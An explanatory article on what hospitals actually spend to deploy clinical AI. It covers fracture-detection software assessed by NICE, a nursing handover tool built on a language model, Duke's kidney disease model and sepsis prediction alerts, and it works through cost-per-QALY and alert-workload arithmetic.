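# The hidden costs of putting clinical AI into use, and why hospitals struggle to estimate them in advance

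## What a clinical AI system costs and how its benefits are counted

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to detect disease, predict a patient's risk or support a clinical decision. Machine learning derives rules from past cases, such as thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, while older software followed rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use clinical AI to look for fractures and tumours on images, or to warn that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Related tools draft clinical notes. Some hospitals buy these systems and others build their own.

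The price of the software is only part of what a hospital pays. Staff also have to connect the system to the hospital's other software, test it, learn to use it, check its output and deal with whatever it finds, and little of that work appears on an invoice. Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for clinical AI*, describe an academic health system that gave a note-writing tool to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user, but had a ten-person team to install it, train people and fix problems. The benefits are at least as hard to measure as the costs, because a system can be more accurate than unaided clinicians without improving patients' outcomes or reducing the hospital's spending.

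### The costs from purchase to removal

Software that detects broken bones is a convenient example. A patient arrives in an emergency department with a painful wrist, a radiographer takes an X-ray, and a nurse or emergency doctor reads it and decides on treatment. A specialist writes the definitive report, sometimes days or weeks later. The software marks suspected fractures for the nurse or emergency doctor. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on whether treatments and technologies are worth their cost, assessed five such products. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) allows hospitals to use four while the companies gather more evidence.

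The first cost is the licence fee, which recurs. Two of the companies gave NICE no price, so its assessors used a notional £1 per scan. For radiology software in general, *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* gives a rough range of €10,000 to €100,000 a year for a single application, excluding the costs of putting it into use. Suppliers may charge by the scan or by the year, and for language models they often charge by the amount of text. The department that wanted the system usually pays the fee; otherwise, it comes from a central IT budget.

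The next cost is integration, the work of connecting the system to the hospital's records, imaging software and daily routine. Experts told NICE that integrating the same kind of product might cost a centre anywhere from £1,200 to £120,000, including its own IT staff's time and the fees of the company that runs its image archive. In pathology, where AI reads slides of tissue, *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* puts the one-off connection fee at £15,000 or more, plus about £1 per slide. At those prices, a laboratory would have to read 15,000 slides before its usage fees equalled the connection fee.

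A hospital then needs to check whether the system works on its own patients, a step called local validation. It can't simply rely on published figures, as the fracture software shows. NICE's committee papers, *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2024), list 16 studies, none from the UK. Readers using one product, Rayvolve, correctly cleared about 70% of people without a fracture in a French study and 85% in an American one. The readers had different training, and the company blamed the lower figure on an outdated version of its algorithm. An English hospital could not have known which result to expect. Local validation takes time from data staff and from senior clinicians, who must establish the right answer for each test case, and the hospital may have to repeat it when the software is updated.

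Training is a one-time cost for the staff in post at launch and a recurring one for everybody who joins later, and it tends to be left out of the accounts. Donovan, Abell and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation costs of hospital-based computerised decision support systems*, found only nine studies that had costed the introduction of such systems, most of them simpler than AI. Labour was the largest implementation cost throughout. In one of the nine, on an Australian system for prescribing drugs, the researchers left training hours out of their economic model because the hospital had hired nobody to cover for the staff being trained. This was accurate as a count of money spent, but the staff still gave up hours they would otherwise have spent on patients or helping colleagues. Economists call the value of that lost work an opportunity cost.

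Once the system is running, it takes up staff time every day, because someone has to open the result, compare it with their own reading and settle any disagreement. Fracture software seems to take little extra time. In the studies that NICE reviewed, reading times rose or fell by a few seconds. Systems that send alerts or draft documents can take much more. Users also need help, and a drug-ordering system in the review by Donovan and colleagues had a help desk of one technician and two pharmacists.

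Monitoring is also a recurring cost, because after launch staff have to check that the system still works, that people use it as intended and that it does no harm. Performance can change as patients, data or medical practice change, which specialists call drift. A clinical expert told NICE that companies should support this monitoring but that NHS staff still have to collect the data.

Clinical AI also has downstream costs, which are the tests, treatment and follow-up that the system's output leads to. A mark on an X-ray may lead to a CT scan or a visit to a fracture clinic, and another department, an insurer or the patient may pay. These procedures are an expense for whoever pays for them, but income for a hospital that earns a fee for each one. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites an estimate of $1.7 million over five years,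 including labour, for a platform with four AI tools. The health system that ran it still reported a positive return because the tools led to additional procedures.

Sooner or later the hospital removes or replaces the system. This may involve exporting data, meeting the remaining contract terms, and retraining staff for the method that replaces it (Wang and Wang, 2026, *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*). Nobody seems to budget for this. None of the nine studies that Donovan and colleagues found estimated the cost of removal, although one used a 15-year time horizon.

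| Cost | One-time or recurring | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or usage fee | Recurring | The department using the system, or a central IT budget |
| Integration | Mostly one-time | Hospital IT staff, plus fees to software suppliers |
| Local validation | One-time, then again for new versions | Data staff and senior clinicians |
| Training | One-time at launch, then for new staff | Frontline staff, within working hours |
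| Checking output and supporting users | Recurring | Nurses, doctors and the help desk |
| Monitoring | Recurring | Clinical, IT and data staff, with the supplier |
| Downstream care | Recurring | Other departments, insurers, public payers and patients |
| Withdrawal | One-time | IT staff, managers and the system's former users |

The implementation cost consists of procurement, integration, local validation and initial training. The operating cost consists of fees, hosting, support, monitoring and the staff time the system takes. Whoever benefits from the system may not share a budget with whoever pays for it. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies remind buyers that the benefit of a radiology tool may fall outside the radiology department.

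### Work, labour value and money

An hour of a nurse's time can be counted in more than one way, and mixing these up causes a lot of confusion about savings. Wang and Wang, who reviewed 12 hospital deployments, distinguish three levels of record. Observed work means that somebody does a task, such as correcting a draft. Labour value is what that time is worth, usually hours multiplied by a wage. Spending is the money that leaves the hospital's accounts. Wang and Wang found plenty of evidence on observed work, less on labour value and very little on spending.

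Their clearest case comes from Taipei Medical University, which runs three hospitals in Taiwan. Nurses there write a handover document on each patient for the colleague who takes the next shift. In October 2024 the hospitals began using a large language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to draft these documents from patients' records. The nurse reviews, corrects and confirms each draft. The tool makes no diagnoses, but it raises the same accounting problem as one that does.

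Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, compared software logs from before and after a large language model began drafting nurses' handover documents. In September 2024, a document took an average of 3.45 to 4.32 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift. From October to December, it took 1.17 to 2.54 minutes, including the nurse's checking. Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. Chen and colleagues estimated that the three hospitals together saved 474 to 981 hours a month.

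That estimate is based on a single month of data from before the change, and it may also be too low. Chen and colleagues multiplied the minutes saved by the number of inpatients, about 22,000 a month, but the logs contain more than 100,000 handover documents a month because nurses write several for each patient. The total would be closer to 1,900 hours at the average saving of 63 seconds a document.

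Chen and colleagues priced nursing time at US$10 an hour, which made the published time saving worth US$4,740 to US$9,810 a month. The language model cost US$1,871 to US$2,464 a month to run. By this calculation, the hospitals' net saving was at least about US$2,300 a month.

The only change in the hospitals' spending that Chen and colleagues document is the new bill for the model, which leaves out the wages of the team that built and connected the system. The hours saved equal the work of three to six full-time nurses, but they were spread across roughly 1,850 nurses. Each nurse saved between 15 and 32 minutes a month, or about an hour on the larger count, which no hospital can take off its payroll. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labour value is not a budget saving unless staffing or overtime falls, and they had not measured overtime.

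The time may still have been useful, because a shortage of nurses had left the three hospitals running only 2,195 of their 2,675 acute beds by May 2025, and nurses can spend extra minutes with patients. Released staff time saves money only if the hospital then pays for less labour or does more with the labour it has. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* on the fracture software makes a similar distinction, listing fees and set-up work under cash items and the hoped-for fall in return visits under capacity.

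### Accuracy in a group of 1,000 patients

Most published results for clinical AI concern accuracy, mainly sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

Take an invented system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 patients of whom 20 have the condition.

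| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system flags 18 of the 20 patients who have the condition (90%) and does not flag 882 of the 980 who don't (also 90%). Yet only 18 of the 116 people it flags have the condition. This share, about 16%, is the positive predictive value. A nurse who responds to every flag will find that more than five out of six flagged patients don't have the condition.

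False alarms outnumber true cases because the system wrongly flags 10% of patients without the condition, and there are 49 of them for each patient with it. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, the same system would flag 450 of them and 50 of the others, and its positive predictive value would be 90%.

Study designs often make this hard to see. In a French study of BoneView, another of the fracture products, the researchers chose cases so that 300 of the 600 adults had a fracture. NICE's assessors accepted the study's sensitivity and specificity but rejected it as a source for positive predictive value. A hospital needs to know how common the condition is among its own patients to estimate how many alerts its staff will answer and how many of those will matter.

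### Putting a value on better health

To weigh such costs against better health, economists need a common unit for health. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in full health. NICE uses it because it combines length and quality of life. The quality part usually comes from a short questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A formula based on the public's judgements of different health states turns the answers into a single number, with 1 for full health. A patient who lives five years at 0.7 instead of 0.6 gains 5 × 0.1, or half a QALY.

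Suppose staff at the invented hospital would catch 10 of the 20 cases early without the system and 18 with it. If early treatment gives each of the eight extra patients half a QALY, the system yields four QALYs a year. Suppose also that a year's share of the implementation cost is £15,000 and the annual operating cost is £20,000. A £250 follow-up test for each of the 116 flagged patients adds a downstream cost of £29,000. Early treatment saves the hospital £1,000 in later care for each of the eight patients, or £8,000 in total.

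The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of the new way of working divided by the extra health it brings:

(cost with the system − cost without it) ÷ (QALYs with the system − QALYs without it)

Here that is £56,000 ÷ 4, or £14,000 per QALY. Whether this is good value depends on how much a health service will pay for a QALY. NICE judged the fracture software against a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the lower end of its usual £20,000 to £30,000 range. In April 2026 NICE raised this range to £25,000 to £35,000 for its technology appraisals, which mostly concern medicines. At that point the government had not yet decided whether to extend the change to NICE's HealthTech programme, which issued the fracture guidance.

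The same figures fit into a sum that works for any clinical AI system:

**net benefit = value of improved care + costs avoided − implementation cost − operating cost − downstream cost**

At £20,000 per QALY, the improved care is worth £80,000. Adding the £8,000 in avoided costs and subtracting the costs of £15,000, £20,000 and £29,000 gives a net benefit of £24,000 a year. Removing the system would add another one-time cost. The £80,000 is the value the health service places on four years of healthy life, but nobody receives it as money. The health service still spends £56,000 a year more than before, even though the system is worth its cost.

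Farmer, Coelho and colleagues (2026) did a calculation of this type for NICE in *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care*. Most of the products had a positive net benefit at £20,000 per QALY, although the margins of error mostly included zero. The main analysis left out the set-up work, but adding a notional £50,000 for it hardly changed the results. This suggests that hidden costs do not always determine whether a product is worth buying, though £50,000 may still matter to a department that has to find it this year. Accuracy affected the results far more. Rayvolve had a negative net benefit, probably because its users' specificity in the analysis was 67% to 75%, compared with 87% for staff without AI, and false alarms cost money. Under pessimistic assumptions about accuracy, none of the products had a positive net benefit.

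### The chain from accuracy to savings

The net benefit of an AI system depends on whether clinicians act on its results, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose that clinicians at the invented hospital are busy, or distrust the system, and treat only four of the eight extra patients early. The hospital still pays for the software and the 116 tests. The gain falls to two QALYs, worth £40,000, and the costs avoided fall to £4,000, so a net benefit of £24,000 becomes a loss of £20,000 even though the system's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

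Better accuracy saves money only if a clinician makes a different decision because of it, the patient does better as a result, and the better outcome reduces what somebody spends. Any of these steps can fail, so Natarajan and colleagues advise hospitals to measure how well a system performs its task and, separately, whether care improves.

The evidence on fracture software is stronger for accuracy than for treatment, patient outcomes or cost. With BoneView, emergency doctors' sensitivity rose from 61% to 74%, and their specificity did not fall. But NICE's clinical experts thought that doctors in ordinary practice miss fewer fractures than the unaided readers in these studies did, so the software would help them less. It is less clear how often the software would change treatment. A specialist reviews the X-ray later anyway, and people whom Farmer and colleagues consulted thought it plausible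 that many of the extra fractures found would be subtle ones needing no different care. None of the 16 studies reported clinical outcomes, so there is no direct evidence on whether patients recover better. The software still misses some fractures, so hospitals would probably go on treating high-risk suspected fractures as a precaution, and Farmer and colleagues could not tell how the software would affect the use of NHS resources.

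## A kidney disease model at Duke: $217,138 to put one model to work in one health system

Duke Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in North Carolina, built its own kidney disease model, so it had no supplier to pay for the predictions. It still spent $217,138 validating the model and fitting it into daily care, according to Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017), in *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024) cited the figure in *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, a reply to a forecast of large national savings from AI.

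### Finding patients before their kidneys fail

Chronic kidney disease usually causes no symptoms until a late stage, when some patients need dialysis or a transplant to stay alive. A common blood test can give earlier warning by measuring creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. Laboratories use the result to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Duke had years of these results, but a doctor looking at one result at a time could easily miss a slow decline.

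The model combined the results with each patient's age, race, blood pressure and other data from health records and insurance claims. Health Data Management's *Predictive modeling improves care, cuts costs for kidney patients* describes roughly the first year of use, which covered 46,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The model estimated that 1,100 of them had more than a 15% risk of kidney failure within five years. Duke excluded more than half of these patients, for reasons such as having moved away, and reviewed the remaining 413. A Duke manager said the model was 80% accurate, but didn't say what counted as a correct prediction. The 15% cut-off is more informative because, if the predictions are right, about 85 of every 100 patients just above it will not have kidney failure within five years, though a doctor may still want to see all of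 them.

From June 2015 a team met every week to review the patients at highest risk. According to Duke Health's *Population Health Management Program Helps Improve Kidney Care*, a kidney specialist and a medical director led the team, which also included a pharmacist, a care coordinator, a care manager and a database analyst. Most often they referred the patient to a kidney specialist. If the disease was stable, they advised the patient's primary care doctor on drugs and follow-up. They put some patients in touch with social workers and sped others towards a transplant. Up to a third of patients whom primary care doctors refer to a specialist never see one. Duke also let primary care doctors ask a specialist for advice electronically, without sending the patient.

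### What the money bought

The $217,138 covers the implementation costs of validating the application and integrating it into clinical work. Judging by that description, it excludes the operating cost of the team's weekly meetings and the downstream costs of the specialist visits, drugs and transplants that followed.

The meetings were probably cheap by comparison. Duke Health says the team reviewed more than 750 charts. The team's software let members decide on a patient within a few minutes. At five minutes each, 750 charts would take six people a combined total of about 375 hours, or $37,500 at an assumed $100 an hour. That estimate excludes preparation and the calls and referrals afterwards.

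Whether Duke got its money back depends partly on how it is paid. The patients belonged to an accountable care organisation, a group of doctors and hospitals that is responsible for the total cost of its patients' care and can share in any savings. Duke can therefore benefit financially from delaying dialysis. A hospital that earns a fee for each treatment could lose income from the same delay. Sendak and colleagues made a similar point in 2024 about several of Duke's other models.

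The savings were still a projection when the 2017 paper came out. Duke researchers presented a spreadsheet for estimating the savings at a meeting that February, according to minutes kept by the US government's institute for kidney research (NIDDK, 2017). The spreadsheet used national averages to model how patients would progress through the stages of kidney disease each year, with and without better care. The researchers had not yet validated it and were looking for organisations to test it.

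Another speaker, Paul Drawz of the University of Minnesota, said that patients who reach kidney failure as hospital inpatients cost $36,000 more over the first six months than those who reach it as outpatients. If that whole difference were avoidable, preventing about six patients from having to start dialysis in hospital would save enough to cover the $217,138. This rough estimate is optimistic, because people who start dialysis in hospital are often sicker to begin with and an accountable care organisation typically keeps only part of what it saves.

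Later evidence on similar programmes is discouraging. The University of Pittsburgh's health system tested a combination of electronic specialist advice, medication reviews by pharmacists and education by nurses in a randomised trial with 1,596 high-risk patients. Patients in the programme were more likely to get the recommended drugs, but their disease did not progress more slowly over 17 months (HMP Global Learning Network's *Population health management expands value based kidney care*). The trial may have been too short, since kidney disease develops over years, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) mentions the pandemic as another possible reason. *Virtual kidney-care companies show no consistent benefit despite billions in investment* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a review of eight commercial programmes that also found no clear slowing, and a fall of only about 0.1% in a health plan's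 overall spending. Neither result tests Duke's model, but both make it risky to assume that finding high-risk patients early will pay for the software.

### From one health system to the whole country

In 2017 Sendak and colleagues also estimated that it would take $38.8 million to repeat the work across all multihospital systems in the United States. That is about 179 times Duke's $217,138, enough for 179 health systems to each repeat all of Duke's work at the same price, or for a larger number to each repeat part of it. This scaling treats Duke as typical, although few health systems have an innovation institute and a university statistics department to draw on. It also assumes that the last system to install the model would have no advantage over the first.

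By 2024 the estimate had become nearly $40 million for "all US hospitals", which can't be right at Duke's price. The country has more than 5,000 hospitals, and at $217,138 each the total would exceed $1 billion. The $40 million figure makes sense only if all the hospitals in a system share one installation, and it leaves out hospitals that belong to no system.

For a single model, $38.8 million is small next to the $28 billion that the federal government spent on electronic health records under a 2009 law. The cost becomes a problem when hospitals want many models. By the same arithmetic, installing a hundred from scratch would cost $3.9 billion.

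### Why a finished model is expensive to install again

The model is software that calculates a risk from a set of inputs, and copying it costs almost nothing. A second hospital could run it quickly if it stored those inputs exactly as Duke does. But hospitals customise their electronic health records, the software they use to keep patients' records and place orders, so staff at the new site first have to find where each input is stored.

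Next they have to work out which entries mean the same thing, because laboratories label creatinine tests differently. A standard set of codes called LOINC exists for this purpose. *Variation in Laboratory Test Naming Conventions in EHRs Within and Between Hospitals* followed creatinine and five other common tests at 121 hospital sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs from 2005 to 2015. Coding improved, and by 2015 about 96% of the hospitals had given an appropriate code to more than 90% of the tests. These hospitals all belong to one national organisation, so hospitals with different owners may do worse. If even a tenth of a patient's blood results are missing, the model may fail to detect the decline it is meant to find.

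Sites also have to agree on who has the disease. A working group at the NIDDK meeting wanted a definition of chronic kidney disease that any hospital's computers could apply, based on kidney function and protein in the urine. Hospitals measure the protein with either a quick urine test or a more exact laboratory ratio, and they record the quick test more often. At three medical centres, only 75% to 83% of patients with a negative quick test had a normal ratio, so a hospital that used the quick test instead of the ratio would wrongly clear about a fifth of them.

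Somebody then has to check the data by hand. The working group planned to test its definition at four sites and compare the computer's results with patients' charts, using reviewers who didn't know those results. Jyotishman Pathak of Cornell University told the meeting that similar work on other diseases takes a lot of experts' time and many rounds of correction.

Last, the prediction has to reach someone who can act on it. Duke had a weekly meeting, specialists ready to take referrals, and a web tool that displayed each patient's test results as a trend. Another hospital may have to put all three in place.

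This work needs people from several departments, although one person may fill more than one role.

| Role | Main work | What a second hospital has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical lead | Chooses the decision that the model should change and wins colleagues' support | All of it |
| Data scientist | Knows the model's design and tests it on patients' data | The local test, and retraining if the model does badly |
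| Machine learning engineer | Turns research code into software that runs reliably | The connections to local systems, but less of the core code |
| Data and IT staff | Find the inputs, deliver them on time and keep them secure | Nearly all of it |
| Clinicians who will use it | Explain what they need to see and try out the display | Most of it |

A hospital also has to decide who looks after the model once the project team moves on. Otherwise, a small change in how staff record a drug can cut off one of the model's inputs without anybody noticing.

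### Whether the second model costs less

Multiplying $217,138 by the number of models a hospital plans to use could overstate the total cost, because some of Duke's money probably went into work that its next project could reuse, such as finding and checking the creatinine results. A hospital that did this work once for all its data might add more models for much less.

The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto has a programme called PREDICT, begun in 2023, in which all machine learning projects use the same data. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the hospital copies data from its records into 18 linked tables, covering visits, diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and more, and updates them every day. Managers' reports and other research use the same tables. When the record software changes, staff can deal with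 the change in one place instead of repairing each model's data separately. The paper cites the Duke paper for the high cost of the usual alternative, in which each project gets its own extract of the data.

Each model still needs a lot of separate work. One SickKids team set out to predict which heart patients in hospital would die or receive a transplant. They then realised that every transplant patient had already been on the waiting list, so doctors would learn nothing new from the prediction, and they changed the target to death or joining the list. Clinicians also have to decide how many alerts they can deal with. In a hypothetical example from Yan and colleagues, one setting produces about 49 alerts a month and catches 75% of the patients at risk, while another produces about seven and catches 19%. Before launch, each model runs for a while with its predictions hidden from ward staff,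 so that clinicians can judge whether it is good enough.

Whether the shared tables pay for themselves depends on how many models use them:

**number of models needed to break even = cost of the shared data ÷ saving per model**

Yan and colleagues don't report what the tables cost, but they say the time and resources needed to create them are the main disadvantage. Suppose, hypothetically, that the tables cost $1 million and reduce the cost of each model from $217,138 to $117,138. Ignoring upkeep, the hospital breaks even at the tenth model. If it launches only three, it spends $700,000 more than it would have by building each one separately, and the reports and research would have to justify that difference.

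A cheaper second model at SickKids would not make the Duke model cheaper at a second hospital. Economies of scope arise when different products share costs, as SickKids's models do, and economies of scale arise when the cost per unit falls as an organisation produces more of the same thing. PREDICT supports the case for economies of scope but offers little support for economies of scale, because its tables are tailored to SickKids, and Yan and colleagues expect difficulties in extending them to other hospitals, even ones with the same record software.

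Research on other health programmes and software is mixed on the benefits of scale. *Identifying and explaining the variability in development and implementation costs*, a study of Dutch programmes for chronic diseases, found that larger organisations tended to spend less on setting them up, perhaps because they already had IT systems and experienced managers. But *Economic evaluation and analyses of hospital-based electronic medical records (EMRs)*, a review of international studies, found that returns rose with scale in small, simple hospital systems and fell in large, complex ones. A big teaching hospital may be able to spread the cost of its data over more models, but it may also have more complicated systems to connect.

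Integration may have become easier since 2017. A speaker at the NIDDK meeting showed a video demonstration of FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records that could make data from different hospitals easier to combine. In January 2025, SickKids was still working to connect its tables to live data in that format. Hospitals without their own AI experts can also use models from the company that supplies their record software, which should save some integration work, but Sendak and colleagues warned in 2024 that many of these models perform poorly in new settings. By then the Duke team had put more than 15 AI systems into use and still saw minimal efficiencies of scale for new sites. Its view deserves weight, but the only integration cost it gave was from 2017, and it was arguing for public investment in shared infrastructure.

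Newer cost figures don't settle the question. The $1.7 million platform with four AI tools cost an average of $85,000 per tool a year, but that includes running costs and doesn't show whether the fourth tool was cheaper to add than the first. NICE's experts gave a hundredfold range for the cost of integrating fracture software, which suggests that the cost depends heavily on what a hospital already has in place. A hospital with well-organised data and a working connection could pay far less than Duke did.

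## Sepsis alerts: the cost of responding to a prediction

Duke's kidney team could meet once a week because chronic kidney disease develops over years. Sepsis can develop within hours, so a hospital that uses a model to predict it must have somebody available to respond at any time of day. Many American hospitals get their sepsis model from the company that supplies their medical record software, but they still need people to respond to the alerts.

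In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). But in the early stages, doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis.

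The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, using age, vital signs, laboratory results and other data. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score that reaches it sets off an alert to a nurse or doctor.

### The Epic model before and after its revision

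Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Three years later, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but only 843 of these were sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. Staff who evaluated each flagged patient once, at the first alert, would have to see eight patients to find one with sepsis. This ratio overstates the benefit, because doctors gave most of the 843 patients antibiotics in time. Treatment was late for only 183 of them, or one for every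 38 patients flagged.

Epic had reported better results. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 50% is no better than chance. Epic reported 76% to 83%, while the Michigan team found 63%. Singh attributed the difference to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, so its model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Epic replied that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). That is true, but the model missed two-thirds of cases even at that threshold, and a higher one would have missed more.

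Those figures no longer apply to hospitals that have switched to the revised model, which Epic released in 2022 and which a hospital can retrain on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the revised model by August 2025, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. The study tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, with thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The revised model had a positive predictive value of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

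Other recent tests gave similar results. Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern US, without showing its scores to clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test at three Tufts hospitals near Boston, using a version not retrained on local patients. In a 2025 study of one emergency department, Currey and Tarabichi found that the revised model had a 90% chance of ranking patients correctly, compared with 77% for the original.

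| Model and setting | Hospital stays or visits | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Patients evaluated per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan | 38,455 | 33% | 12% | 8 |
| Revised, four health systems | 227,091 | 60% | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Revised, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 82% | 11% | 9 |
| Revised, Tufts | 31,951 | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |

The improvement is probably larger than the last column suggests, because the newer studies include many emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Sepsis is rare among them, which lowers the positive predictive value. But the revised model can't make a reliable prediction in the first hour of a visit without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis developed it before the model could produce a usable score.

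The table counts each patient once, but a nurse may get several alerts about the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether the model correctly predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, false alerts per true alert rose from six to 24. Hospitals can reduce repeat alerts by silencing a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence left the model little better than chance, probably because an early false alarm suppressed the later alert that mattered. Retraining on local patients might have improved that result, but a hospital should test a silencing rule before relying on it.

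### Duke's nurses and Sepsis Watch

Duke built its own system, Sepsis Watch, for its main hospital's emergency department, which had about 200 visits a day. Duke's earlier automatic warnings about deteriorating patients had tired out staff without improving outcomes. This time, while designing the model, a team of statisticians, data scientists, engineers, nurses and doctors also planned who would respond to its predictions. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the result.

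The alerts go to a rapid response nurse, who also looks after patients elsewhere in the hospital. The nurse carries a tablet that shows emergency patients on coloured cards, black for those who meet the criteria for sepsis and red for those at high risk. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about each of these patients, and the doctor decides whether to treat. The nurse then follows up on the antibiotics and tests that are due within three and six hours. Before Sepsis Watch, only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department had antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours.

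Duke had planned a 12-month pilot. The project began in April 2016, and the system went live in November 2018, after a three-month trial on live data. Duke estimated the staff time at about 8,000 hours, not counting the students and trainee doctors who helped. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $800,000, almost four times the cost of putting the kidney model into use. Some of the money went toward infrastructure that other projects at Duke now use.

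The nurses and emergency doctors had seldom worked together. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between them. Nobody had planned the work that came after launch. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) described how the nurses did most of the work of fitting the system into the hospital, and called this "repair work". The nurses were phoning doctors about patients they had not seen, and suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor reversed the usual hierarchy. Royer (2020), in a summary also titled *Repairing Innovation*, says that some emergency doctors didn't regard sepsis as a priority and felt that the calls limited their judgement. The nurses had to find ways to get the doctors to act without annoying them.

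They also began filling in a standard paper form alongside the tablet. At first they passed treatment requests through the nurse who managed arrivals, but they later phoned the patient's own nurse because this worked better. The 8,000 hours cover the work of getting the system into use, so that total probably excludes most of the nurses' work after launch.

### The hours that alerts take

Duke's team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, which allows 15 minutes for each. No study cited here timed the calls, so 15 minutes is an assumption, and it may be too high for nurses who have other duties. If staff respond once to each flagged patient, the workload is:

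**staff hours a year = hospital stays × share flagged × minutes per alert ÷ 60**

At a hospital with 20,000 stays a year, the original Epic model would flag about 3,600 patients a year, or ten a day, if it performed as it did at Michigan. Responding to them would take about 900 hours, which is roughly half of one full-time job, or $54,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. About 440 of the flagged patients would have sepsis, so staff would spend about two hours for each case found. Only about 95 of those 440 would otherwise have been treated late, which works out to about nine and a half hours for each of them.

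The Michigan team calculated that staff who responded to every alert would do 109 evaluations for each patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours. At 15 minutes each, those evaluations would take about 27 hours per sepsis case.

The $54,000 estimate also holds only if the hospital already has a nurse on duty with time to spare. Alerts come at night and at weekends, so a nurse dedicated to them would have to be on every shift. Covering all 8,760 hours in a year would cost about $526,000, and the nurse would spend nine-tenths of the time waiting. Duke avoided this expense by giving the work to nurses it already employed, who may have had less time for other patients as a result. On an average day, Sepsis Watch showed them 21 patients who needed a call. At 15 minutes each, that comes to about 1,900 hours a year, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. At that rate, the nurses would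 spend as long responding to the system in little more than four years as Duke's staff had spent building it.

### Choosing the threshold

A hospital can reduce this work by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more cases. Dutta and colleagues report results for the revised Epic model at two thresholds. The table below converts these results to 20,000 patient visits, and sepsis would develop in 588 of them.

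| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 60% |
| Patients flagged | 4,240 | 1,760 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 484 | 353 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 104 | 235 |
| Staff hours at 15 minutes per patient | 1,060 | 440 |

At the lower threshold, staff evaluate about nine patients for each case caught. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches 131 more cases but flags 2,480 more patients, so each additional case takes 19 evaluations, or nearly five hours. A hospital choosing a threshold should look at the 19 evaluations per additional case, because the average of nine includes the easier cases that the higher threshold already catches.

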